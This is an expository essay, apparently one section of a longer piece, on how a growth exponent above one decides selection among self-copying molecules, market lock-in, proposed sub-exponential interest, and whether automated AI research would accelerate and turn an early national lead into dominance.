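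(k₁ + k₂) u (1−u) (u − k₁/(k₁ + k₂))

where k₁ belongs to the resident and k₂ to the newcomer. This is a standard equation for a moving front, and the front advances towards the type with the smaller k. A newcomer twice as efficient would need a third of a stirred vessel, but without stirring it needs only one patch above a critical size and spreads from there. The critical size is smaller when the newcomer's advantage is larger and when the molecules move more slowly. Chance, or a favourable corner, still has to produce the first patch.

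Closed compartments such as vesicles (small membrane bubbles) have a similar effect. In a vesicle with ten strands, a newcomer twice as efficient as the established type needs four copies to take over. Random copying and division could produce four copies, but not the roughly 333,000 needed in a single flask of a million strands. If vesicles divide when their contents have doubled, those with better contents multiply faster, and selection between vesicles can follow the exponential law. Kamimura and Kaneko found exponential growth in their simulated pair of molecules when one type both copied itself and decayed much more slowly than the other. Each of the rare, slow molecules then gathered a cluster of the fast ones, and the clusters divided.

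Compartments also limit parasites, because a vesicle full of parasites dies without harming its neighbours. John Maynard Smith criticised hypercycles for their vulnerability to parasites soon after Eigen and Schuster proposed them, and *Law of Mass Action Type Chemical Mechanisms for Modeling Autocatalysis and Hypercycles* (2020) credits him with showing that they need compartments to work. Szostak and colleagues describe a stronger result by Szathmáry and László Demeter. In their simulations, genes that competed within vesicles persisted without forming a hypercycle, because vesicles with a balanced set outgrew the others. Hypercycles in vesicles were more sensitive to harmful mutations than these simple packages of genes, although the packages do not by themselves solve the problem of copying errors.

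### Changing resources

An established winner is also vulnerable to a food shortage. Sakref and Rivoire note that a super-exponential type needs a higher concentration of food the rarer it is. In their equations with p = 2, and with the rate constant and outflow rate set to 1, the type can persist only if the inflow has a food concentration of at least 2. As the inflow concentration falls from 3 to 2, the type's own concentration declines from 2.6 to 1, and just below 2 it collapses to zero. An exponential type with the same constants would decline smoothly from 2 to 1 over the same range and survive until the inflow concentration fell to 1.

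Restoring the food after a shortage doesn't bring the hyperbolic type back, because the few survivors are too rare to grow. While the resident occupies the vessel at an inflow of 3, a newcomer twice as efficient needs an amount above 1.3 to grow. In the empty vessel, where food is plentiful, it needs only 0.17. A shortage therefore lowers this threshold about eightfold but doesn't remove it, and the next winner is again whichever type becomes common first.

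Dilution also weakens the lock through the unaided copying term in the hypercycle equation. Eigen and Schuster note that this term dominates at low concentrations and ordinary selection returns. Suppose that every strand of the resident ring copies itself unaided at 0.01 a year, and the ring's q is 0.1. At a total concentration of 1, the resident grows at 0.11 a year, so a rare newcomer can spread only if it copies itself unaided at 11 times the resident's unaided rate. At a total of 0.01, the resident grows at only 0.011 a year, and a 10 per cent advantage in unaided copying is enough.

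### What chemists have made

Whether anyone has built a hypercycle depends on a distinction that many chemists missed. Szathmáry (2013), in *On the propagation of a conceptual error concerning hypercycles and cooperation*, separates help with replication from help with formation. In a hypercycle, strand 1 helps existing copies of strand 2 to make more copies. In the systems that chemists often called hypercycles, molecule 1 joins fragments into molecule 2, and molecule 2 joins other fragments into molecule 1. No copy of molecule 2 has to be present for the first step. With the food held constant, the two cases are

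help with replication: dx₁/dt = k x₁ x₂ and dx₂/dt = k x₁ x₂

help with formation: dx₁/dt = k x₂ and dx₂/dt = k x₁

If both molecules start in equal amounts, the first pair grows hyperbolically with p = 2 and the second exponentially, so only the first leads to selection that cannot be undone. Szathmáry compares the mistake to confusing momentum with kinetic energy and warns that it leads people to apply theorems about hypercycles and cooperation to systems the theorems don't cover.

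The best-known case is a network of peptides that David Lee, Reza Ghadiri and colleagues described as hypercyclic in *Nature* in 1997. Szathmáry explains that its peptides helped to form one another. The team withdrew the claim in a correction the next year, but he lists several later papers that repeated it. By the same test, Lincoln and Joyce's pair of RNA enzymes, each of which joins the fragments of the other, is not a hypercycle. The second pair of equations predicts its steady hourly doubling.

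In 2012 Nilesh Vaidya, Niles Lehman and colleagues reported that fragments of an RNA enzyme assembled into cooperative networks. According to *Hypercycle (chemistry)*, some fragments could only assemble copies of their own kind, and these selfish systems grew faster than the cooperative ones when the two were kept apart. Szostak and colleagues accept that cooperation had an advantage over selfish cycles in the experiment, but say the network was not a hypercycle. Szathmáry also says it was not, and criticises the commentary that *Nature* published beside the paper for treating it as one.

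Ryo Mizuuchi and Norikazu Ichihashi came closer to showing RNAs that help each other replicate. In 2018 they reported that two RNAs persisted together in small water droplets in oil, one carrying the gene for a copying enzyme and the other the gene for an enzyme that supplies building blocks. In 2022 their group described a single RNA that had evolved into five coexisting lineages, some of them parasites, with one lineage helping all the others to replicate. The RNAs depend on each other's products, but the help goes to every strand in the droplet, whereas in a hypercycle each strand helps a specific successor.

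Eigen and Schuster's example from nature was a virus, the bacteriophage Qβ. Its RNA enters a bacterium and directs the production of part of the enzyme that copies it, so more RNA yields more enzyme, which copies more RNA. They call this a rather trivial hypercycle because it has only one member. They calculated its hyperbolic growth curve from equations and did not measure it. In those equations, the amount of enzyme eventually rises with the square root of the amount of RNA, so the growth order of the RNA is about 1.5. The bacterium's limited supplies would soon end such growth.

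*Autocatalytic Networks at the Basis of Life's Origin and Organization* (2018) reports no known published example of a chemical hypercycle. Sakref and Rivoire wrote in 2023 that nobody had demonstrated super-exponential growth of an autocatalytic species in an experiment, and none of the replicators above contradicts this. But their claim is too broad if applied to all autocatalysis. When iodate reacts with arsenous acid, the iodide that forms speeds up its own production, and chemists have measured a rate law with a term in the square of the iodide concentration. At high enough iodide concentrations, the growth order is therefore close to 2 until the iodate runs low. But iodide has no variants that pass on their differences, so this reaction can't show whether an established type would keep out a better one.

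## The same exponent in markets and money

A flask usually holds so many strands that chance hardly affects which type prevails. But a young company may have only a hundred customers, and gaining or losing a few can change its prospects. Mathematicians model this with a random version of the growth law. Balls arrive one at a time, and each lands in one of several bins with probability proportional to x^p, where x is the number of balls that bin already holds. Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, in *Balls and Bins Models with Feedback*, treat the bins as companies and the balls as customers. One of their examples is two instant messaging services that don't work well together, so new users tend to prefer the one with more people to talk to.

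### Balls and bins

The outcome depends on p much as it does in a reactor. When p is above 1, after some point every new ball lands in the same bin. When p is exactly 1, the shares settle at values that depend on chance. Two bins that start with one ball each are as likely to end near 10 and 90 per cent as near 50 and 50. When p is below 1, the shares become equal.

Drinea and colleagues proved that one bin's share approaches 100 per cent when p is above 1. In *A probabilistic model for establishment of neuron polarity*, Khanin and Khanin (2000) had already proved the stronger result that the losing bins stop receiving balls. They were modelling young nerve cells, which grow several similar branches. One branch becomes the axon, the cell's long output fibre, and the others stop growing.

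*The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback* (Oliveira, 2018) gives a short proof that uses the date of infinity. Suppose each bin fills independently, and a bin with n balls waits 1/n^p on average for the next one. When p is above 1, the waits add up to a finite time even for infinitely many balls, so each bin would become infinitely full at some finite moment. The bin that gets there first wins, because the other holds only a finite number of balls at that moment.

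Suppose one messaging service has 200 users and the other has 100. The table gives the probability that the next user joins the larger service, and the approximate size of the smaller service once the two have a million users in total. The sizes come from Drinea and colleagues' approximation, which ignores randomness.

| Growth order | Chance that the next user joins the larger service | Users of the smaller service at a total of one million |
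|---|---|---|
| p = 1/2 | 59% | 497,000 |
| p = 1 | 67% | 333,000 |
| p = 1.1 | 68% | 178,000 |
| p = 1.5 | 74% | 1,090 |
| p = 2 | 80% | 200 |

At p = 2 the smaller service gains only about 100 more users, however many people join. Drinea and colleagues calculated the average final size exactly as 201, so the approximation works well here. At p = 1.1 the smaller service would also eventually stop growing, but only at about 5 × 10^13 users, far more than there are people.

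The larger service is the more likely choice in every row, even at p = 1/2, where the two end up almost equal. Popularity can therefore attract customers without producing a monopoly. A monopoly forms only if a service's attraction rises more than proportionally with its size.

Chance matters most at the beginning. If two bins start with one ball each at p = 2, there is a 54 per cent probability that one of them receives every ball that follows. If they start with 1,000 balls each, the drift towards monopoly is much slower. Oliveira shows that a bin with 52 per cent of a large number of balls will almost certainly never fall to 51 per cent. But a clear leader may take a long time to emerge. At p = 2, the probability that the weaker bin still holds, say, a tenth of the balls halves each time the number of balls doubles. At p = 1.1, the number of balls must grow about a thousandfold for that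 probability to halve.

These results assume that customers choose one after another, each knowing what the previous ones chose. *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018) considers balls, which here represent customers, that arrive in groups. With p = 2, if the remaining million users all chose at once, about 200,000 would join the smaller service, compared with about 100 if they chose in turn.

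### Competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur found a similar tendency to monopoly in the spread of new technologies. In his 1983 paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, half of the adopters naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each adopter chooses whichever technology offers the higher payoff at that moment. Experience improves a technology, so its payoff rises with the number of people who have already adopted it.

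Suppose an adopter's natural preference is worth 10 units, and each earlier adopter adds 1. At first all adopters follow their own preference, and A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random. If A gets 11 adopters ahead, its extra payoff outweighs the preference for B, so even people who would naturally choose B choose A, as does everyone after them. One of the two technologies reaches this point after 121 adopters on average. Arthur calls the result lock-in. If the preference for B were worth only 5, A would need a lead of 6 and B a lead of 11, so A would win 65 per cent of the time.

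Arthur's model has no threshold at p = 1. Any gain from adoption, however small, leads to lock-in if it continues indefinitely. If each earlier adopter added 0.1 units instead of 1, one technology would still win, but only after about 10,200 adopters on average. The bins model differs because some customers still join the smaller company, whereas all of Arthur's adopters take the better offer. Arthur notes that the two technologies can share the market if the gains from experience run out. "Increasing returns" is a looser idea than a growth order above 1, so evidence of increasing returns in an industry doesn't show that its companies grow hyperbolically.

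Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that chance events can lock an economy into an inefficient technology, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not easily get it out. The example above shows why, since if A is 50 adopters ahead, a subsidy for B of less than 40 units changes nobody's choice, while one of more than 60 makes everybody choose B. Four leading journals had rejected the paper over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*.

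Arthur's best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters to stop the typing bars of his machine from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout, and it stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. Arthur also suggests that steam cars might have been as good as petrol cars with equal development. He writes that petrol gained its decisive edge between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars.

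### Did inferior technologies win?

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that early choices can have lasting effects, but doubt that markets often get stuck with a bad technology. They argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that a market has failed only if somebody could have known at the time that another choice was better, and there was a practical way to bring it about. If two technologies are equally good, nothing is lost when one wins by chance. If the loser's advantages become known only later, nobody made an avoidable mistake.

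Liebowitz and Margolis also argue that ownership can prevent such mistakes. In an example from Arthur's 1989 article, the first adopter receives 10 units from technology A and 4 from B, but B becomes better for everyone when there are more than 30 adopters. Arthur's adopters choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that B's owner could pay people to adopt it early and recover the money later. With 100 adopters expected, they calculate that B's owner could profitably spend up to 2,090 units this way, and A's owner only 1,450.

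Drinea and colleagues' main historical case is the contest between the Beta and VHS video formats, which they cite as a victory for early adoption over arguably better technology. Sony began selling Betamax recorders in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The VHS machine that RCA introduced in the summer of 1977 could record for four hours, twice as long as Beta, and VHS outsold Beta within months. Beta lost despite its early lead, apparently because customers wanted longer recordings.

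Liebowitz and Margolis also call the QWERTY story highly problematic, including economic historian Paul David's claim that typists who switch to the rival Dvorak keyboard recover the cost within ten days. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) conclude that claims of lock-in to inferior technologies have no empirical support in private markets, though less is known about other settings.

Their criticism is strong on efficiency, because the cases that made lock-in famous are weak evidence that markets settle on the worse option. But a good technology can eliminate its rivals as thoroughly as a bad one, and VHS did become the dominant format. Their remedy may even speed up the elimination, since an owner who pays for early adoption is buying a lead.

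Lock-in to one technology is also different from dominance by one company. Arthur assumes that anyone may use either technology. Other typewriter makers adopted QWERTY, and Matsushita, Hitachi, Sharp and Mitsubishi all backed VHS, the winning video format, and competed to sell it.

### Interest on a power of the principal

In their paper on money, von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry propose that central banks should be able to change both the interest rate and the growth order of assets and debts. Banks would pay interest on an "effective principal", c^p, instead of on the principal c.

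| Principal | Effective principal at p = 0.9 | At p = 1 | At p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 | €501 | €1,000 | €1,995 |
| €1 million | €251,189 | €1 million | €3.98 million |
| €1 billion | €126 million | €1 billion | €7.94 billion |

At p = 0.9 and an interest rate of 5 per cent, €1,000 would earn 2.5 per cent in the first year, and €1 billion would earn 0.6 per cent. At p = 1.1, the same sums would earn 10 and 40 per cent. Small departures from 1 have large effects over time. In a century at 5 per cent, ordinary compound interest (p = 1) multiplies any sum by 148, but von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry calculate that p = 0.95 would multiply €1 by 87 and €1 billion by only 5.5. They hope that growth below exponential would reduce inequality and make debt crises less likely. Szathmáry later added that it might encourage start-ups and small savers, and acknowledged that neither he nor von Kiedrowski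 is a trained economist.

Under the proposal, the interest depends on the unit of account, a difficulty they don't discuss. At p = 0.9, €1,000 earns interest on €501. The same sum counted in cents is 100,000 units, which earns interest on 31,623 cents, or €316. To pay the same interest, a bank would have to change the rate whenever it changed the unit. Ordinary compound interest doesn't have this problem.

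They also apply the growth orders to companies, using Arthur's distinction between resource-based firms, which have diminishing returns, and knowledge-based firms, which have increasing returns. They expect "survival of the common" among knowledge-based firms and hope that sub-exponential interest would give clever start-ups a better chance against them. But they don't measure the growth order of either kind of firm, and diminishing returns alone don't guarantee coexistence. In Arthur's example of hydroelectric power, costs rise because the good dam sites run out. If all the power companies compete for the same sites, one company's growth hinders its rivals as much as itself. The weaker competitor then gains no advantage from being small, as with strands that pair equally readily with every other type.

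### What a company would have to be like

The reactor results apply to companies only if each company's growth depends on its own size. This is roughly true of a company that grows by reinvesting its profits or because its users attract more users, but not of one that raises money from outside investors. Selection among hypercycles is once-for-ever because a better newcomer starts far below the size it needs to win, but a new company can borrow money and sell at a loss until it passes that size.

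Sub-exponential growth protects weaker rivals only if competitors also stay whole, because splitting increases growth when p is below 1. At p = 0.9, €1 billion in one account has an effective principal of €126 million, but the same money in a thousand accounts of €1 million has an effective principal of €251 million. An owner who kept opening new accounts so that none exceeded €1 million would get ordinary exponential growth, much as stirring restores exponential growth in fibres by breaking them. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry ask whether banks would need a European tax number to link one person's accounts. A company could split into subsidiaries in the same way, and its weaker rivals would then lose their protection.

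When p is above 1, by contrast, companies gain from merging. Suppose three equally efficient companies have sizes of 5, 4 and 3, and p is 2. If none of them merge, the largest wins. If the smaller two merge into a company of size 7 without losing anything, the merged company wins.

Finally, the results assume that competitors can't copy what makes the leader grow. Suppose that every company can use the whole industry's knowledge, so that company i grows according to

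dxᵢ/dt = kᵢ xᵢ S^(p−1)

where S is the combined size of all the companies. If they are equally efficient and p is above 1, the industry as a whole grows hyperbolically, yet the ratio between any two companies never changes. If one is more efficient, it gains on the others even if it starts very small, as it would under exponential growth. Hyperbolic growth of an industry therefore doesn't imply that its leader will pull away.

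Real companies fall between full sharing and none. Before launching Betamax, Sony gave Matsushita and JVC technical details of the machine, hoping to make it the common standard. When JVC showed its VHS recorder a year after the launch, according to Liebowitz and Margolis, a Sony representative called it a copy of Betamax.

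## Whether AI research that improves AI grows hyperbolically

AI companies may reach a point where their products do the research that improves them, and each company's growth would then depend directly on its own size. Better AI systems would find improvements sooner, but each improvement uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are usually harder to find. The growth order depends on which effect is stronger.

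### Kurzweil's loop

The inventor Ray Kurzweil described a simple loop in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing speed that a given sum of money buys. Speed is proportional to knowledge, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their speed:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

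Combining these gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is exponential growth. So computers that help people build better computers don't necessarily produce faster-than-exponential growth.

Kurzweil reports that the doubling time of computing power fell from three years early in the twentieth century to two years in the middle and one year by 2005. To explain this acceleration, he added to his model the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially with time. Then dW/dt is proportional to N × W, and W grows as an exponential of an exponential, which is finite on every date. The relative growth rate of W rises only because N rises with time, and N does not depend on W. Two competitors with the same access to N would therefore have the same relative growth rate on any date, and the ratio between their levels of W would stay constant.

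Sandberg asks in *An overview of models of technological singularity* why resources should not also grow with knowledge. If resources N are proportional to knowledge W, then dW/dt is proportional to W² and p is 2. Even if N is proportional only to W^0.1, p is 1.1 and W still reaches infinity in finite time.

Kurzweil knew that any power above 1 has this result. He rejected such powers because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. But endless exponential growth, which he accepted, would eventually need infinite resources too. He preferred W log W, arguing that a network's value to each user rises with the logarithm of its size.

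The roboticist Hans Moravec used a different link between knowledge and computer speed in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He reasoned that independent innovations multiply one another. If one advance in circuits and another in chip layout each double a computer's speed, together they quadruple it. He therefore set V = e^W, where V is computer speed and W is knowledge. If computers do all the research, dV/dt = V², so speed grows hyperbolically. Moravec thought this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, but he found that speed still became infinite at a finite date under weaker assumptions.

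| Assumption | Growth of knowledge | Date of infinity? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed proportional to W | exponential | no |
| The same, with resources growing by the calendar | double-exponential | no |
| Extra growth from a W log W term | double-exponential | no |
| Speed proportional to W, resources proportional to W | hyperbolic, p = 2 | yes |
| Speed proportional to W² | hyperbolic, p = 2 | yes |
| Speed equal to e^W | faster than any fixed power of W | yes |

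### The research equation

Recent work replaces these guesses with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. For AI, A is the efficiency of the software, meaning how little computing power (compute) it needs to reach a given level of ability. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures the gain from more research effort. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At λ = 0.5 they make only 1.4 times as much, because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts the same researchers' annual percentage gain by 29 per cent.

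With a fixed number of researchers, the growth order (the exponent on A) is 1−β, so growth is sub-exponential whenever β is above zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) finds that this exponent has been well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady growth has therefore required ever more researchers.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of compute C. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so L = C × A, and the equation becomes

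dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth order is p = 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ > β, that is, when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1.

For example, let λ be 1 and β be 0.5. After efficiency doubles, the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much work, but the AI workforce is twice as large, so that doubling takes 71 per cent as long. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can accelerate in calendar time even as improvements require more and more work.

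The value of r determines whether growth accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on β, because p = 1 + β(r−1). With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and p is 1.5. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, r is also 2, but p is only 1.1, so a small lead would widen very slowly. Some authors, including the philosopher Toby Ord in Forethought's paper on intelligence explosions, instead use r for 1 + λ − β, which is p. The two quantities pass 1 together but generally differ elsewhere.

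Ord also points out that the equation describes growth in the number of AI researchers, not in their intelligence. He treats it as a rough lower bound because the systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Estimates of r

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so researchers estimate r from human ones. If efficiency has grown by a steady percentage each year, the rising difficulty of ideas must have exactly offset the rising research effort. That requires β times the growth rate of A to equal λ times the growth rate of effort, so r is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this the conventional model. If software has improved faster than research inputs have grown, the model predicts an explosion once AI does the research.

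Cunningham and colleagues took a 2024 estimate that AI software becomes three times as efficient each year. Staff numbers and compute for experiments also grew about threefold a year, which puts r at 1, on the boundary. But they list several other estimates, and the answer depends on which one is used. The table assumes throughout that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
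|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | initial training, small scale | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | initial training, largest scale | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | initial training | 1.00 |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of development | 1.14 |
| 10-fold | all stages of development | 2.10 |

The range therefore includes both fading and explosive growth. Effort may also have risen faster than threefold recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. A faster rise in effort would lower r unless progress sped up too.

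Older estimates support only part of the argument. Epoch AI in 2024 and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025 studied the history of software and AI algorithms. According to Cunningham and colleagues, both studies found that accumulated ideas alone don't accelerate their own growth, so β is above zero and explosive growth would need another feedback loop, such as AI labour.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use these values in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* to calculate that the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about 1.5 years of full automation if r stayed constant and no other bottleneck appeared.

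The research equation gives a way to check this. Under hyperbolic growth, the pace has risen tenfold once nine-tenths of the time to infinity has passed. The table assumes λ = 1, the most favourable case, and shows two starting paces.

| r | p | Years to a tenfold pace, starting from 3-fold a year | Starting from 10-fold a year | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 1,000,000-fold |
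| 1.5 | 1.33 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 1.47 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 130-fold |

If λ is 0.5 instead, every period is twice as long. Chan and colleagues' 1.5 years is within the range, but the same values of r are compatible with anything from ten months to about ten years.

The last column shows a more serious problem with the lower estimates. At r = 1.2, software would have to become a million times as efficient before the pace rose tenfold. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain between 2019 and 2026 in the efficiency of reaching the level of GPT-2, an early language model. If r is only slightly above 1, software could easily reach the limit of possible efficiency gains before anyone noticed much acceleration.

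The value of λ might also be lower in an automated laboratory than in the past. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies employ thousands today. Past growth rates are a poor guide to how well so many researchers would work in parallel.

### When compute runs short

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. If experiments are a bottleneck, a larger AI workforce speeds up progress less than it otherwise would.

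Suppose that research effort is labour^a × (compute for experiments)^(1−a), where a is labour's share, and that the compute is fixed. The growth order falls to

p = 1 + aλ − β

and it exceeds 1 only if r is above 1/a. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that is labour's share, r would have to exceed 3, more than any value in the tables above. If labour and compute can't replace each other at all, a falls towards zero as AI researchers multiply, and growth becomes sub-exponential. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily one replaces the other, but their results were inconclusive.

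More efficient software might also let the same chips run more experiments. If the number of experiments they could run grew as fast as the AI labour they could supply, the original p = 1 + λ − β would return. Whether this happens depends on whether small experiments give useful results about large systems. Chan and colleagues conclude from limited data that software progress alone could not cause an explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. They also note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and they regard the question as open.

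Training compute could impose a separate limit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T stays at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising A further has no effect. Software has improved faster at large scales than at small ones, which gives this model some support. But developers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because their runs were growing, and with fixed compute they might have found other methods.

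But compute can grow if better AI earns money that buys more chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine this economic loop with the links between different fields of research. In Cunningham and colleagues' simplified version of their condition, growth accelerates when the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. A research loop of strength 0.6 and an economic loop of strength 0.5 would therefore accelerate growth together, but neither would alone.

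In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. But Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, say we lack data on which tasks will resist automation and how much they would slow research. The economic loop is also slow, because the manufacturing and construction needed for new chips take years.

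### Infinity needs ever shorter rounds

Ord's objection applies even if r is above 1 and compute is plentiful. The equations treat progress as continuous, but a new AI system can't help with research until somebody has designed and trained it. He calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the generation time.

Suppose that A starts at 1. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², with time in years, A becomes infinite after one year. If A instead improves once a year, with each generation adding A², it reaches 2 after the first year, then 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after the fifth. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date. The same is true for any fixed generation time, however large each finite improvement is, because only a finite number of improvements fit before any date.

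Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if infinitely many generations of AI fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If the researchers are AIs that work at the speed of their computers, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes two years, all of them together take four. Generations can also shorten too slowly for this. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, a thousand generations take 7.5 years, a million take 14.4, and the total grows without limit.

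If the generations do shrink fast enough, the gain from each hardly matters. Adding 1 to A every time would be enough.

The time between AI generations probably can't shrink towards zero. Chan and colleagues estimate that current training runs take up to three months or more. Developers can improve a finished model without repeating that stage, but it is unclear how much improvement such methods allow. Ord describes some improvement loops that take only seconds, such as a model rewriting the software around it, and others that take decades, such as developing a new method of making chips. He expects the quick loops to run out of improvements if nothing else changes.

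If generations have a minimum length, Ord considers it plausible that growth would start at the exponential rate human researchers can achieve, accelerate as AI shortens the generations, become exponential again at a much higher rate, and finally level off. If generations could not fall below three months and each one doubled A, A would grow 16-fold a year during the second exponential phase.

The argument rules out little that forecasters expect, since Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in literal infinity. It does show that even when r is above 1, the steeper growth lasts only while the generations are getting shorter. That can still widen a lead, and Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would produce ten years of progress in each calendar year.

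### What AI adds to AI research in 2026

In practice, AI systems do part of the research and people do the rest. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much of the loop is already working, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. Doubling the efficiency of the software adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each point raises research effort by about 15 per cent, so that 4.5 points double it.

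They estimate the actual gain at about 9 per cent a point, based on a survey in which Anthropic engineers said that its Claude models made them four times as productive. That fourfold gain is spread over the 16 points between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

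Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. People's work is also only one part of research effort, so the overall gain is smaller still. If company inputs stayed fixed, the loop today would therefore produce growth that slows down.

However, 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the gains per point have been rising. If half of the fourfold gain had come from the last four points, each of those points would have added about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains haven't reached the threshold, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

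Developers' own figures have risen much faster. Chan and colleagues report that the AI-written share of Anthropic's approved code went from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. These are Anthropic's figures about its own products, and Chan and colleagues include employees of both Anthropic and OpenAI.

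Even accurate estimates of AI's share of the work would not measure the speed of research. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest as slowly as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 80 per cent it would go five times as fast, and no faster while people still did the remaining 20 per cent at the old speed. The same limit applies to software. If two processes use equal amounts of compute and AI eliminates the compute needed for one of them, the whole becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI speeds up the parts of research that are easy to check until the other parts hold it back.

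Chan and colleagues describe AI progress in recent years as rapid but largely steady. Companies tripled their staff and compute each year, and the research equation predicts steady progress from human researchers under those conditions. Steady progress would be hard to explain if a self-sustaining loop were already running, but it doesn't rule out a loop that starts when automation is nearly complete.

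The choice of scale also affects whether progress looks steady. An index that gains the same number of points every year grows linearly, but its exponential, which Cunningham and colleagues use as their measure of capability, grows exponentially. Some measures can even become infinite without a dramatic change in the system. Ord's example is the average time between a system's mistakes, which becomes infinite when the system stops making mistakes on a particular kind of task. He thinks METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system can complete, has a similar weakness, since a system could have an infinite horizon on the test tasks and still lack abilities such as learning from few examples.

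Expert forecasts also differ. In a METR pilot study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that the growth of effective compute, which combines chips and software efficiency, would triple in speed by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the study's, because a system could build its successor without making progress three times as fast.

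Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their software's efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and direct measures of how much AI contributes to research. These numbers would narrow the range for r considerably. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period cannot show whether growth would reach infinity, because that depends on how the loop behaves at capability levels nobody has reached.

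## Whether an early lead in AI would become dominance

If AI research grows hyperbolically, a small lead widens by itself. The lead may still fall short of dominance, because it can widen slowly and a rival with more chips can catch up. To see how far a lead could go at most, suppose that nobody copies, steals or buys the leader's discoveries.

Dominance can be economic, as when one country produces 99 per cent of the world's output, or military, as when one country can disarm every rival. A country might achieve military dominance with a much smaller economy than economic dominance requires.

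### One country against the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought compares the American and British economies. It relies on a feedback loop that starts once AI and robots can do all human work. A country can then spend its output on more AI labour, which raises output and pays for still more labour. The essay's graphs use p = 2. Davidson thinks output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to reach the vast majority of world output, whereas recent doublings have taken about thirty years.

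The exponent p strongly affects how much a leading country must grow to become dominant. Suppose a country starts with 60 per cent of world output and the other countries, trading as one economy, have 40 per cent. At p = 2, the country reaches 99 per cent of world output after its own output has grown about 200-fold, which takes fewer than eight doublings. At p = 1.2, its output must grow about 1.8 million-fold, or about 21 doublings, to reach the same share.

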